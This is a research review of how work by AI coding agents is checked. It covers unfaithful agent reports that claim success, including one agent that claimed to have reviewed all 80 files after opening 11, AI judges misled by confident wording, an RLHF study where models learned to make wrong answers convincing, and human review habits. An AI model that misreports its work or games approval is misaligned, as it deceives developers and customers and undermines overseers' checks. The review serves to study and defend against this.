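| Model | No outside check | No false alarms | 1 in 10 correct submissions rejected | Half of correct submissions rejected |
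|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49% | 64% | 64% | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 | 44% | 60% | 58% | 47% |

Occasional false alarms mattered little, because the agents' needless repairs usually left the work passing and only about 1.5% broke it. Frequent false alarms wasted effort, though. When half of the correct submissions triggered one, needless repairs took up about a third of all calls to the model.

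False alarms did more damage in new conversations, where the agent had no record of why it had written the code that way. At the lower rate of false alarms, between 3.5% and 11.4% of needless repairs broke a working test, depending on the model. Opus 5.5 completed 69% of the 100 chains without an outside check and 76% with a perfect one. When half of its correct submissions triggered a false alarm, it completed 67%.

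## Agents' reports of success and the AI judges that read them

A developer's program kept failing because its database tables were missing, so the developer asked a coding agent to repair the setup. The agent added calls to a routine that creates the tables, and reported that the tables would now exist before anything tried to read them. The developer restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent re-examined the routine only after the developer objected. It then found that the routine discarded every batch of database commands because each batch began with a comment.

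*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) takes this case from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. The agent did make the edit, but it never checked whether the tables existed. A developer who accepts work because the agent reports success is treating that report as a check. Developers often do this when they hand over a long task and come back to a summary, and later agents often do it when they continue the work from notes.

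### What agents get wrong in their reports

Yang and colleagues call a report *unfaithful* if it makes a claim about the agent's own work that is false or goes beyond what the record of the work supports. To find clear examples, they looked for conversations in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted that it was wrong or unsupported. They compared 339 of these claims with the record and sorted them into four categories:

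| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | An agent reported "Done" after sending its change to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | An agent added four items to a list of six and reported 14 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | An agent blamed one audio component for a silent player without isolating the cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | An agent reported that a fix was running well, citing a health check of an older version |

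The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to more than one category.

Some agents that overstated their success had done real work. The agent that reported "Done" had merged the changes, passed 225 tests and pushed a branch. But it had pushed to the main copy of the project, and the pull request it was supposed to update followed a branch in the contributor's copy. In another case, an agent tested a plugin's startup using a mock of the program that would load it. The test finished in 19 milliseconds and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but the plugin hung on the user's next attempt.

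An agent can also misread a check that it did run. One agent ran Biome, a linter, and kept only the lines of output containing the word "Checked", which left "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." The agent reported "All clean." But the output it kept shows only that the linter ran, and can appear alongside error messages. A later run found a formatting error.

Agents sometimes report work they never did. In *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Nolan, 2026), the computer scientist Stuart Russell tells Fortune about a user who gave Claude Code 80 files to review and repair. The agent said it had finished all 80 and supplied a full report, but it had opened only 11. This is a second-hand account of a single case. The year before, OpenAI had warned that its Codex agent sometimes falsely claimed to have finished extremely difficult or impossible tasks, such as changing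 code that didn't exist.

Sorting out an unfaithful claim took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent activity. The medians were lower, at 3 messages and 5.6 minutes. These times exclude the user's own reading and testing between messages. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these cases, compared with 18% in other sessions. Some were probably as unhappy about the broken software as about the report.

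### How many reports contain an unfaithful claim

The admitted cases can't show how common the problem is. Yang and colleagues chose them because they contained an unfaithful claim, so they provide no count of the reports without one. The collection also leaves out every false claim that nobody noticed. For example, it would not include the case of the missing tables if the developer had not restarted the server.

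The same selection may distort the shares in the table. A user soon finds out that a feature doesn't work, but may never learn that the agent's explanation of an old bug was wrong. Overstated success may therefore make up a larger share of admitted claims than of all unfaithful claims.

To estimate how often work reports contain unfaithful claims, Yang and colleagues drew 500 other sessions at random and took one report from each where they could, whether or not anyone had complained. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of the resulting 435 reports (37.24%), and two or more in 100.

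This figure applies only to the sample. SWE-chat contains only public projects whose developers agreed to share their logs, and a session with many reports contributed no more than a session with one. The researchers did not count a claim as unfaithful when the record was inconclusive, so the true share in the sample may be higher. A report with an unfaithful claim can still be useful. The agent that miscounted the list, for example, had created all four new items.

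Agents' admissions of failure seem much more reliable than their claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a study of coding agents that build and improve other agents, the record did not support nine of the final reports, all of which claimed completion. The record contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion. In one of the nine unsupported reports, GPT-5.6 Sol said that its final program produced the required output for both trial cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run.

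### Comparing a report with the record

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to check reports. The model receives a finished report and the record of the work behind it, but nothing that came afterwards, so a user's later complaint can't reveal the answer. It identifies the checkable claims, looks for evidence on each one, and returns a judgement with the relevant excerpts. Its instructions are based on the four categories. For example, it has to check whether a result belongs to the version named in the report.

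For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same reports and records and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. They scored both methods on 2,356 claims from 409 of the sampled reports:

| Method | Unfaithful claims detected | Alarms that were justified |
|---|---|---|
| Simple question | 59.7% | 78.8% |
| FaithDetector | 87.0% | 90.9% |

These rates imply that about a fifth of the claims were unfaithful. About 10% of the claims that the simple question didn't flag were unfaithful, compared with about 3% of those that FaithDetector didn't flag.

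In one report, the agent said a list had "infinite scroll", which loads more entries as the reader scrolls down, but the code loaded them only when the reader pressed a button. Checking with FaithDetector revealed this error, but asking the simple question did not. FaithDetector was too strict about another report, in which the agent said an installation command had created a file. The command had succeeded and normally creates that file, but the agent had not checked that it existed.

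The people who labelled the claims may have made some of the same mistakes as the detector, in which case its scores overstate how well it works. The detector also can't make up for a weak check. If an agent reports that twelve tests passed, and they did, the report is faithful even if the tests would have passed on broken code.

### Right verdicts with the wrong facts

Agents can also reach the right verdict about a test but describe the evidence wrongly. Gao studied this separately from the repairs described earlier, by giving two models records of test runs to interpret. The experiment used 16 tests from nine tasks. Gao varied whether the models received the complete record of the run and whether they received the bug report, which produced 128 outputs.

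All 122 verdicts the models delivered were right, but 16 outputs got facts about the run wrong. Another 11 had the facts right but claimed more than the evidence allowed, as a model would if it concluded from one passing test that a whole bug was fixed. Only 95 of the 128 outputs both had the facts right and stayed within the evidence, which grading the verdicts alone would not have shown.

The opposite also happens. In one condition of another experiment, Qwen3 had the facts right in 40 of 50 responses but gave the right verdict in only 32. In the other eight of those 40, it wrongly declined to give a verdict.

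### Success that the database contradicts

Customers usually can't inspect any record of an agent's work. If an airline's agent falsely tells a passenger that a refund has gone through, the passenger may not find out for weeks. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) compared what agents claimed with the final state of the system to measure how often they falsely claim success.

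Most of the data comes from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecom company. A program checks each run by comparing the final database with the one the task required. Advani collected 9,876 runs by models from eight families and searched the agent's last message in each of the 1,730 failed runs. Phrases such as "successfully" or "has been processed" marked a claim of success, and phrases such as "I cannot" or "transferring you to a human" marked an honest failure. A message with both kinds of phrase, or neither, counted as ambiguous. Advani checked 200 of the labels by hand and agreed with 91.5% of them.

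| Domain | Runs | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

The last three columns are shares of the failed runs. Most runs succeeded, so the 616 false successes make up only about 6% of all runs. If every successful run ended with a claim of success, about 93% of those claims were true.

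In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can also check the state of the system, for example while the agent helps repair a device. This may explain the low rate there, since a customer who can see that nothing has changed can say so. But telecom is the only domain in tau2-bench where the customer can do this, it has only 15 false successes, and it differs from the other two domains in other ways. Advani treats the explanation as a hypothesis.

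The rate also varied between models, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model writes out long reasoning before it answers. In the false successes, it used that reasoning to argue that the action should have worked, but did not check whether it had.

Advani repeated the measurement on AppWorld, where agents run errands in simulated apps for email, payments and shopping. These agents finish by writing "success" or "fail" in a status field, so Advani didn't have to interpret their wording. Two of the four agent designs never wrote "fail", and Advani left them out. Agents of the other two designs claimed success in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs that had a status.

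Agents using the two designs wrote "success" 2,014 times, but only 589 of those claims (29%) were true. All 454 of their reports of failure were correct. The high rate of false claims is weak evidence about current agents, because the runs used the older models GPT-4o, GPT-4-Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder.

### Why the AI judges believed the agents

Companies often use a second language model as a judge that reads the record of a run and decides whether the agent completed the task. Advani tested five such judges on tau2-bench: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3-70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Each judge gave a verdict and a confidence, which Advani combined into a suspicion score for the run.

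The measure of a judge's performance was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that the judge is more suspicious of a randomly chosen false success than of a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that guesses scores 0.5.

The best score from any judge was 0.640, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached when it could not see the agent's final message. Checklists and instructions to go through the run step by step did not raise any judge above that score. Sonnet scored only 0.632 even when Advani gave it the full task specification, including the actions the agent should have taken.

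The judges seem to have taken confident wording as a sign of success. Advani also had them compare false successes with honest failures. Neither group had completed the task, so a good judge would have been equally suspicious of both, but the judges were more suspicious of the honest failures in roughly 70% to 82% of pairs. Wording can't be the whole explanation, though, because hiding the final message raised the scores of only four of the five judges, and by less than 0.08 each.

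A judge that rewards confident claims can also do harm in training. Yang and colleagues point to Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that simulates the results an agent's tools would return. It learned to add assurances of success to those results, which raised its scores from a judge without making the simulation more accurate.

On AppWorld, the best judge reached an AUROC of 0.54, but this low score is weak evidence against the judges. The test compared false successes with admitted failures, and a perfect judge would have rejected both and scored about 0.5. The judges saw only the list of requests that an agent had sent to the apps. According to Advani, they treated a long and complicated list as a sign of completion, even when the agent had read data without changing any.

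Advani also trained simple classifiers on the words and pairs of words that occur in a run. On tau2-bench tasks left out of training, they reached an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85. Their most useful clues included phrases such as "has been" and "successfully", the same confident language that had reassured the judges. Advani had used similar phrases to label the runs, so the classifiers might simply have learned to spot those phrases. But on an easier version of the test, hiding the final message, where Advani had found the phrases, lowered the AUROC only from 0.932 to 0.924.

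Unlike the judges, the classifiers learned from labelled runs, which gave them an advantage. They also depend on the vocabulary of the business they were trained on. They scored at most about 0.70 when trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse, so a company would need to label examples from its own service.

Advani reports that if people review a tenth of all runs, chosen by the classifier or the judge, the best classifier would find 72% of the false successes and the best judge 13%. Half of the classifier's alarms would be false. This comparison is unfair to the judge, because the published figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the runs in the classifier's test and about 45% in the judge's. Even a perfect judge that flagged a tenth of the runs would have found only about 22% of the false successes in its test. AUROC scores are a fairer comparison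 because they don't depend on the proportion of false successes, and the classifier's is still higher.

The AppWorld classifier scored 0.95, but the result has little practical use because the classifier was separating false successes from admitted failures, which anyone can do by reading the status field.

### Judges that examine the work

Newer studies suggest that a judge's success depends heavily on what it can see. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested this on a simulated support desk by inserting one mistake into each of a set of correct runs. In one type of faulty run, the agent refunds the right amount without first checking that the customer is eligible, and sends the customer the same reply as in the correct run.

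A small model that saw only the customer's request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of the faulty runs with unchanged replies, depending on the type of mistake, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often. When Mohammadi showed the same model every step and told it to check each one, it caught all 200 of these faults and flagged none of 100 correct runs.

The step-by-step judge was still poor at checking the reply itself. Mohammadi had added one of four invented promises to some replies. The judge caught one of these promises every time, but flagged the other three only once in 42 runs. These were artificial mistakes in short runs, and real mistakes may be harder to find.

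Judges can do well on real runs too. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, collected 931 runs by agents that operate phone apps and had people label each as a success or a failure. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash with up to 48 screenshots of each run, agreed with the labels 90.9% of the time, compared with 85.5% when it saw only the last screenshot. This test was easier than Advani's because it included every kind of failure, not only those in which the agent claimed success.

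A high overall accuracy can hide many false passes. Microsoft's Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, compared three judges of web-browsing agents with human labels on two sets of runs, one of 140 and one of 106. They measured how many failed runs each judge passed and how many successful runs it rejected:

| Judge | Failed runs passed | Successful runs rejected |
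|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | 45% and 60% | 24% and 12% |
| WebJudge | 22% and 40% | 33% and 12% |
| Universal Verifier | 1% and 8% | 32% and 31% |

The Universal Verifier is Rosset and colleagues' own design. It writes its criteria from the task alone, before it processes the run, so the agent's actions can't influence them. For each criterion, it then selects the most relevant screenshots from the whole run. If a screenshot contradicts the agent's account, the verifier relies on the screenshot.

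Using a stronger model alone did not give the same result. It did more to make the judge stricter than to help it tell successful runs from failed ones. When Rosset and colleagues put the Universal Verifier's model, GPT-5.2, into the WebVoyager judge, false passes on the first set fell from 45% to 10%, but rejections of successful runs rose from 24% to 44%.

Even a full set of screenshots may not show whether a file was saved, but a judge that can use the system can open the file to check. In Shi, Wang and colleagues' *AJ-Bench* (2026), judges with such access had F1 scores 0.13 higher on average than judges that only read the record. F1 combines the share of successes a judge recognises with the share of its passes that are right. The judges with access still scored only 0.72 out of 1. Access doesn't guarantee good judgement. The code reviewers in BOBA-Bench could run tests and were right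 barely more than half the time.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, give the judge explicit rules about evidence. Their system classes an agent's message that it has finished as "asserted", and a file or database that the judge has read for itself as "attested". An asserted claim can suggest where to look, but it can never establish on its own that a requirement is met. Sun and colleagues compared this system with a judge that only read the record, using the same model for both:

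| Benchmark | Failed runs passed, reading only | Failed runs passed, VeriCUA | Pass reliability, reading only | Pass reliability, VeriCUA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone apps) | 15.4% | 7.7% | 79.3% | 90.6% |
| OSWorld (desktop programs) | 27.9% | 13.9% | 68.2% | 80.3% |
| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 24.8% | 5.4% | 42.9% | 77.4% |

Going by the figures, agents completed about a quarter of the ScienceBoard tasks and more than two-fifths of the OSWorld tasks. This difference largely explains why the reading-only judge's passes were much less reliable on ScienceBoard.

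VeriCUA rejected about 80% of the agents' false reports of completion. Part of its advantage comes from the 18% to 30% of runs it left without a verdict, which the table counts as rejections. A company that wants only reliable training examples can discard those runs, but on an ordinary task someone would still have to check them.

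## How people check code written by AI

A person, not an automated judge, decides whether to accept much of the code that AI writes. Researchers have studied how people decide by surveying them, watching them work and running experiments. Surveys reach the most people, but they show only what people remember and choose to report.

### What developers and scientists report

Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, surveyed 116 regular users of AI coding assistants in Bangladesh, about three-quarters of them software engineers. The researchers sent the survey to their professional contacts, encouraged them to forward it, and posted it in Facebook groups for Bangladeshi software engineers, so the respondents may not be typical of developers in Bangladesh or elsewhere.

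A quarter of the respondents (25.0%) said they thoroughly read every line of generated code before running it. Another 44.8% read the code but expected to miss subtle errors, and 30.2% skimmed it or ran it immediately. The most common check was to run the code and look at the output (73.3%), followed by tracing its logic mentally (66.4%). Far fewer used unit tests (26.7%), which each test one small part of a program, or asked a colleague to review the code (20.7%).

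All but one of the respondents (99.1%) had at least once accepted AI-written code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. This figure doesn't measure how often such bugs get through, and most programmers have probably done the same with their colleagues' code.

Respondents who read more carefully reported accepting buggy code less often (a rank correlation of −0.53) and were much less likely to accept code because it "looks right" (−0.68). But each correlation compares answers from the same people, so, as Latif and colleagues acknowledge, part of the pattern may reflect general conscientiousness. About half of respondents with eight or more years of programming experience read every line, compared with only 10% to 13% of those with up to seven years.

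Scientists often write programs to find out something they don't yet know, so they can't simply compare the output with the right answer. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, analysed 506 accounts from a 2025 survey, mostly by researchers at American universities. Each respondent described one task they had given an AI tool and how they had decided whether the result was acceptable. An account could mention several checks:

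| Check mentioned | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Running the code | 52.8% |
| Looking at the output | 22.5% |
| Reading the code | 19.4% |
| Looking at a plot or other image | 16.2% |
| Domain knowledge or intuition | 11.1% |
| Consulting documentation or published work | 8.9% |
| Comparing with an earlier or known result | 7.5% |
| Running a test suite | 2.8% |
| Asking another person | 2.0% |

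The true shares are probably higher, because someone who wrote "I ran it" may also have looked at the output. Most respondents used chatbots such as ChatGPT, not agents that can run and test code themselves.

The scientists' programming experience did not predict which checks they reported, or how many. This differs from the Bangladeshi survey's finding, perhaps because Latif and colleagues asked about usual habits and O'Brien and colleagues about a single occasion. The task seems to have mattered more than experience. Of the 88 accounts of debugging, 31 mentioned only running the code, compared with 7 of the 59 accounts of mathematical or scientific computing. More than half of those 59 described combining several checks, such as comparing the output with published results and working out a quantity by hand.

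The checks scientists reported did not predict how confident they were in their evaluation either. Scientists tended to be more confident if they trusted the tool (a correlation of 0.33) or thought they could have done the task without it (0.30). O'Brien and colleagues suggest that trust in the tool may partly replace checking. But short written answers may be too crude to reveal a real link between checks and confidence.

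In a survey by Snyk, which sells security tools to developers, 56.4% of software professionals considered insecure suggestions from AI assistants common, according to *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024). *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, in which 84% of developers used AI coding tools and nearly half of these users did not trust the output. The paper also cites a finding by Sonar, which sells code-checking software, that developers rarely write tests before asking an AI for code. The AI often writes both the tests and the code, and the user then has to check whether both match the request.

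### What people do when researchers watch

Latif and colleagues also watched 14 developers build a small web application with their own AI tools. Partway through, they asked each developer to explain, repair or change a specific part of it. Developers who had written the important code themselves went straight to the right file. Three others could not find the file, and two of them had checked their work almost entirely by using the application, without reading the code.

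Two developers who had typed almost none of their code did as well as those who had written theirs by hand. Their teams gave the agent shared instructions, so it organised the code in a way the two developers already knew. Another developer accepted output he doubted because he had already paid to generate it, and planned to fix any bugs later.

In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional software engineers about security and then watched 14 of them use Google's Gemini on programming tasks. The task instructions did not mention security, although the interviews had just raised the subject. Only two of the 14 engineers caught a security problem.

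One of the two engineers was building a feature that lets users update their profiles. She noticed that the AI's code took the user's ID from the request, so anyone could change another person's profile by sending that person's ID. The other engineer asked the AI whether any security concerns remained, and its answer covered attacks that overwhelm a service with requests, which he had not considered.

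The remaining twelve either did not look for security problems or were satisfied with code that still had some. In the interviews, some engineers had described the AI as a junior colleague whose work needs checking, but they did not consistently ask it for secure code. The sample is small, and the engineers had less reason to be careful with code that nobody would use. One said he was satisfied with the output for the study but wouldn't have been at work.

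### When a result looks right

In many of these checks, people look at a result and decide whether it seems right. Researchers disagree about how well this works in data analysis. O'Brien and colleagues describe a study in which Gu and colleagues watched 22 professional analysts check analyses written by AI. The analysts began by checking what the AI had done, and turned to the data when something seemed wrong. Looking over the size and contents of a table helped them catch errors. But O'Brien and colleagues also cite research in which the same habit made people overconfident in wrong results.

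Both findings can be right, because only some errors are visible in a result. Suppose an analyst asks an AI to add each patient's latest blood test to a table of 1,000 patients. If the code adds every test, the table may grow to 3,000 rows, and the analyst will probably notice. If the code adds each patient's first test, the table still has 1,000 rows of ordinary-looking values. The analyst will find this mistake only by comparing a few patients' values with the original records.

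An easy remedy is to run the code on data with a known answer. One scientist in O'Brien and colleagues' survey made two small files for which the right result was easy to work out, and tried the AI's code on those first. Unlike asking the same AI to explain its code, this provides evidence from outside the conversation.

Checking whether AI-written code looks right is a weak check. Language models learn from large amounts of human-written code, so even their wrong programs tend to have sensible names and a familiar structure. Suppose that 60% of an AI's programs are correct, and that 95% of the correct ones and 80% of the wrong ones look right to a reader. Then about 64% of the programs that look right are correct, only slightly more than the 60% among all programs.

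People also tend to trust an automated system's output over their own judgement, which researchers call *automation bias*. Bappy and colleagues note that this bias tends to grow when a system performs well on average, which makes its occasional failures harder to notice. A confident explanation can strengthen the bias. One developer told Latif and colleagues about merging a change after only skimming it, because the AI had supplied a tidy summary of the unusual cases it claimed to handle. The developer had relied on the summary's confident tone instead of reviewing the code properly.

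O'Brien and colleagues cite experiments showing that explanations can make people rely more on an AI whether or not it is right. Having people work on a problem before they see the AI's answer reduces this overreliance, but it takes more effort.

### Experiments on security

It is hard for people to judge whether code is secure because an insecure program can work perfectly in normal use. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) had people do security-related programming tasks with or without an AI assistant. The study used five tasks in Python, JavaScript and C, according to *Using AI Assistants in Software Development*. Participants with the assistant wrote significantly less secure code than those without it, and were more likely to believe their code was secure.

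That experiment had 47 participants and used an early OpenAI model, as Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*. For their own, larger experiment, they recruited freelance developers through Upwork and assigned each one to use no AI, the free version of Gemini or the paid version. All the developers built the same part of a web application, in which users register, log in, and add or delete links. The researchers instructed them to pay attention to security.

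After excluding people who had used the wrong tools, the researchers had 159 participants, 53 in each group. They gave each working program one point for avoiding each of five common kinds of vulnerability, and asked participants to rate the security of their own work:

| Group | Working programs | Average security score (out of 5) | Average self-rating (out of 7) | Insecure password storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
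| No AI | 47 | 1.81 | 5.23 | 40.4% |
| Free Gemini | 41 | 2.07 | 5.41 | 17.1% |
| Paid Gemini | 50 | 2.26 | 5.48 | 20% |

Average security scores were slightly higher with Gemini, but the differences were not statistically significant. Perry and colleagues had found that AI made code less secure. This experiment gives no sign of that, but it doesn't establish that Gemini made the code safer either.

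Developers in all three groups, including the one without AI, were overconfident about security. They rated their programs' security well above the middle of the scale, but the average program avoided only about two of the five vulnerabilities. In every group, at least 93% of the programs were open to cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious website makes a user's browser send requests the user never intended.

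The results may conflict because Gemini is a newer system and because Jost and colleagues used a single web application in one language instead of a range of tasks. Other early experiments also found less harm than Perry and colleagues did. Jost and colleagues describe one with 58 students in which an AI assistant raised the rate of security bugs by no more than 10%. In another, with 25 students and professionals, people who used GitHub Copilot wrote more secure code on harder problems.

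More experienced programmers wrote somewhat more secure code in the Gemini experiment, but security experience made no significant difference. Some participants said they used their programming knowledge to test and correct Gemini's suggestions. But the researchers had only the finished code, so they couldn't tell whether better checking explained the higher scores.

### When training rewards approval

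In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested people's checking more directly. They examined whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common training method that makes a model more likely to give answers people approve of, also makes its wrong answers more convincing.

The researchers had too few human judgements of programs to train on, so they needed a substitute for human approval. In a pilot study, evaluators had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The researchers therefore rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two easiest tests for a problem. This reward correlated with evaluators' verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as the evaluators' verdicts correlated with one another (0.63).

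Ten students with Python experience then judged programs the model had written before and after this training, without knowing which were which. They had 10 minutes for each program and could write and run their own tests. The researchers compared the students' verdicts with the results of full test suites, which averaged 34 tests per problem.

After the model was trained, the share of its programs that the students approved rose by 14.3 percentage points, but the share that were correct barely rose. On problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, the students approved 29.6% of the earlier programs and 47.9% of the later ones. They spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become less careful.

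The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read than the original model's. They had fewer separate functions and a more complicated structure, so the students had to rely more on tests. Some of these programs passed every test a student wrote, while the original model's wrong programs typically failed the first one. In one example, the trained model's program passed all of the student's tests but only 26.8% of the full suite. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the suite, but its mistake was easy to find.

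Wen and colleagues found the same effect with questions about long passages of text. A different group of evaluators had three minutes per question. Here the reward came from models trained on people's actual judgements. Training with one such reward raised the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted from 41.0% to 65.1%, and training with another raised it from 46.7% to 70.2%. The trained models still invented evidence, but more convincingly, and they contradicted themselves less.

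When the researchers rewarded correctness itself, the model got better at the tasks, and its wrong answers misled evaluators far less often. This suggests that the weak reward caused the problem, as in other cases of reward hacking.

These were small models by current standards, and evaluators with more time might have caught more errors. The programming result comes from only ten students, and the rise in their error rates was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

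### Reviews of AI-written changes

Many software projects also have code review, in which someone other than the author examines a pull request before the project accepts it. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, studied reviews in popular projects on GitHub, a site that hosts software. They compared pull requests by AI agents with a sample of pull requests by people, using projects that had both:

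| Pull requests | Number | No recorded review | Reviewed only by AI | Reviewed with a person taking part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By AI, all projects | 33,596 | 61.4% | 22.7% | 15.9% |
| By AI, projects with both | 9,616 | 28.9% | 41.0% | 30.1% |
| By people, projects with both | 5,574 | 34.5% | 34.7% | 30.8% |

The figure of 61.4% is misleading on its own. In projects with both AI-written and human-written pull requests, the AI-written ones were slightly more likely to get a review, and people took part about equally often for both kinds. Most of the AI-written pull requests without a review came from the other projects, where about three-quarters of AI-written pull requests had no review. A missing record also doesn't prove that nobody looked, because a maintainer can read a change without leaving a comment.

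People's role in the reviews differed more. In projects with both AI-written and human-written pull requests, 25.9% of human comments on the AI-written ones were instructions to an AI agent, such as a command to fix a linting failure, compared with 1.6% on the human-written ones. The remaining comments included brief approvals such as "lgtm" ("looks good to me"), which Duma and colleagues counted as human review because they couldn't reliably separate them from substantive comments. The researchers did not measure whether reviewers found errors.

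Other evidence suggests that AI-written code takes more effort to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports that Zhong and colleagues analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. Reviewers may have looked harder, or the code may have needed more repair. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) notes that studies using the same collection of pull requests reach opposite conclusions about review effort, depending on which agents and projects they include. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that review records also show little about how individual reviewers decide what to trust.

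Many projects also run an automated build that compiles and tests each change. A passing build might make reviewers less careful, or it might free them to look for problems that the tests miss. *Impact of Continuous Integration on Code Reviews* (2018) found that more people took part in reviews after passing builds, possibly because they felt more confident reviewing code that already worked. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) adds that build results influence whether a project accepts a change, although projects sometimes accept changes whose builds failed. Accepting them may be reasonable, because some failed builds pass when rerun without any changes, as *Repeated Builds During Code Review* (2023) explains.

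The number of reviewers doesn't show how closely they read the code. Researchers could test whether a passing build makes reviewers less attentive by showing them the same faulty change with and without one.

### When a light check is enough

People who check AI-written code lightly may be making a sensible choice, because checking takes time and many errors do little harm. O'Brien and colleagues argue that for a cosmetic change to a plot, looking at the plot may be the right check. Several engineers in Bappy and colleagues' study said they review internal or experimental code less strictly than production code.

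A rough calculation shows when a check is worth the time. Suppose a fifth of an AI's programs are wrong, and a ten-minute check catches half of the errors. The check then finds an error one time in ten, so it saves time on average only if an undetected error would waste more than 100 minutes. An error in a payment system easily could, though one in a throwaway script may never waste that much.

Some developers seem to put their effort where a missed error would do the most harm. In the study by Latif and colleagues, the job developers most often kept for themselves was setting up a project and choosing its packages, the ready-made code it depends on. An out-of-date package is easy to avoid during setup but hard to trace later.

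This reasoning works only if people can judge how likely an error is and how much harm it would do. The freelancers in the Gemini experiment rated insecure programs highly for security, and the scientists' confidence was not clearly related to the checks they reported. An error can also harm someone else, such as a user whose profile a stranger can edit. And code first written for quick exploration can later support a published result. O'Brien and colleagues cite papers in healthcare and public policy that had to be retracted because of coding errors.

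## Machine-checked proofs and the statements they prove

Unlike a test, a proof checker can rule out an error for every input. To use one, a person or an agent writes a theorem in a formal language, where every term has an exact definition, and a proof in steps small enough for the checker to verify.

The checker is also a program, and it can have bugs. In Lean, a popular language for such proofs, a small component called the kernel checks every proof. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents have become good at finding bugs in the kernel. He published two reports on such bugs in August 2026. Lean now includes four additional kernels, so users can check the same proof with different software. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that its checking method never accepts a contradiction, assuming that set theory is consistent.

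Breitner, the creator of con-leche, recounts in *Riemann con leche* (2026) how mathematicians used it to recheck an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November 2026. Breitner has not seen any agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody had asked it to. People can therefore treat a checked proof as correct, but they still have to find out whether the theorem means what they intended.

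Suppose an agent writes a sorting function and proves that it returns a list in ascending order for every input. A function that always returns an empty list satisfies this theorem too, because an empty list has no elements out of order. The theorem also has to require that every value appears as many times in the result as in the input. If it required only that the same values appear in both, the function could still turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3.

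These two conditions allow only one answer for a list of numbers but several for customer records sorted by city, because customers from the same city can appear in any order. Someone who wants those customers to stay in their earlier order has to add a third condition.

### Security software written and proved by agents

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a large collection of security software that AI agents wrote and proved. The agents ran first on GPT-5.5 and then on Claude Opus 4.8. They wrote encryption routines, network protocols and a messaging client, mostly in SPARK, a part of the Ada programming language designed for proofs. A human supervisor directed the agents and reviewed the results but wrote none of the agents' code or proofs.

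In SPARK, each procedure can have a *contract* with a precondition, which must be true when the program calls the procedure, and a postcondition, which must be true when the procedure finishes. For example, a procedure that reads one byte from a buffer might have the precondition that the requested position lies inside the buffer.

The tool GNATprove uses the contracts and the rules of the language to generate *proof obligations*, statements that must hold for the program to meet its specification. One obligation might be that a particular caller always requests a position inside the buffer, and another that a sum never exceeds the largest number the program can store. GNATprove passes the obligations to automatic provers, and an obligation is *discharged* once a prover proves it. The automatic provers could not prove two of the facts the agents needed, so an agent wrote those proofs in Isabelle,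 a system that checks longer proofs step by step.

In total, GNATprove discharged 49,280 obligations, but what they established varied widely:

| Part of the collection | Obligations | What the proofs established |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic library | 34,820 | Correct results for hashing, AES encryption and X25519 key agreement; mainly freedom from run-time errors for the rest |
| Hash map, written by a person | 5,039 | Correct results |
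| TLS 1.3 and messaging client | 3,496 | Freedom from run-time errors |
| Certificate authority | 2,696 | Correct results for reading certificates and web messages; freedom from run-time errors for signatures |
| IKEv2, for private networks | 2,039 | Freedom from run-time errors |
| SSH, for remote logins | 1,190 | Freedom from run-time errors |

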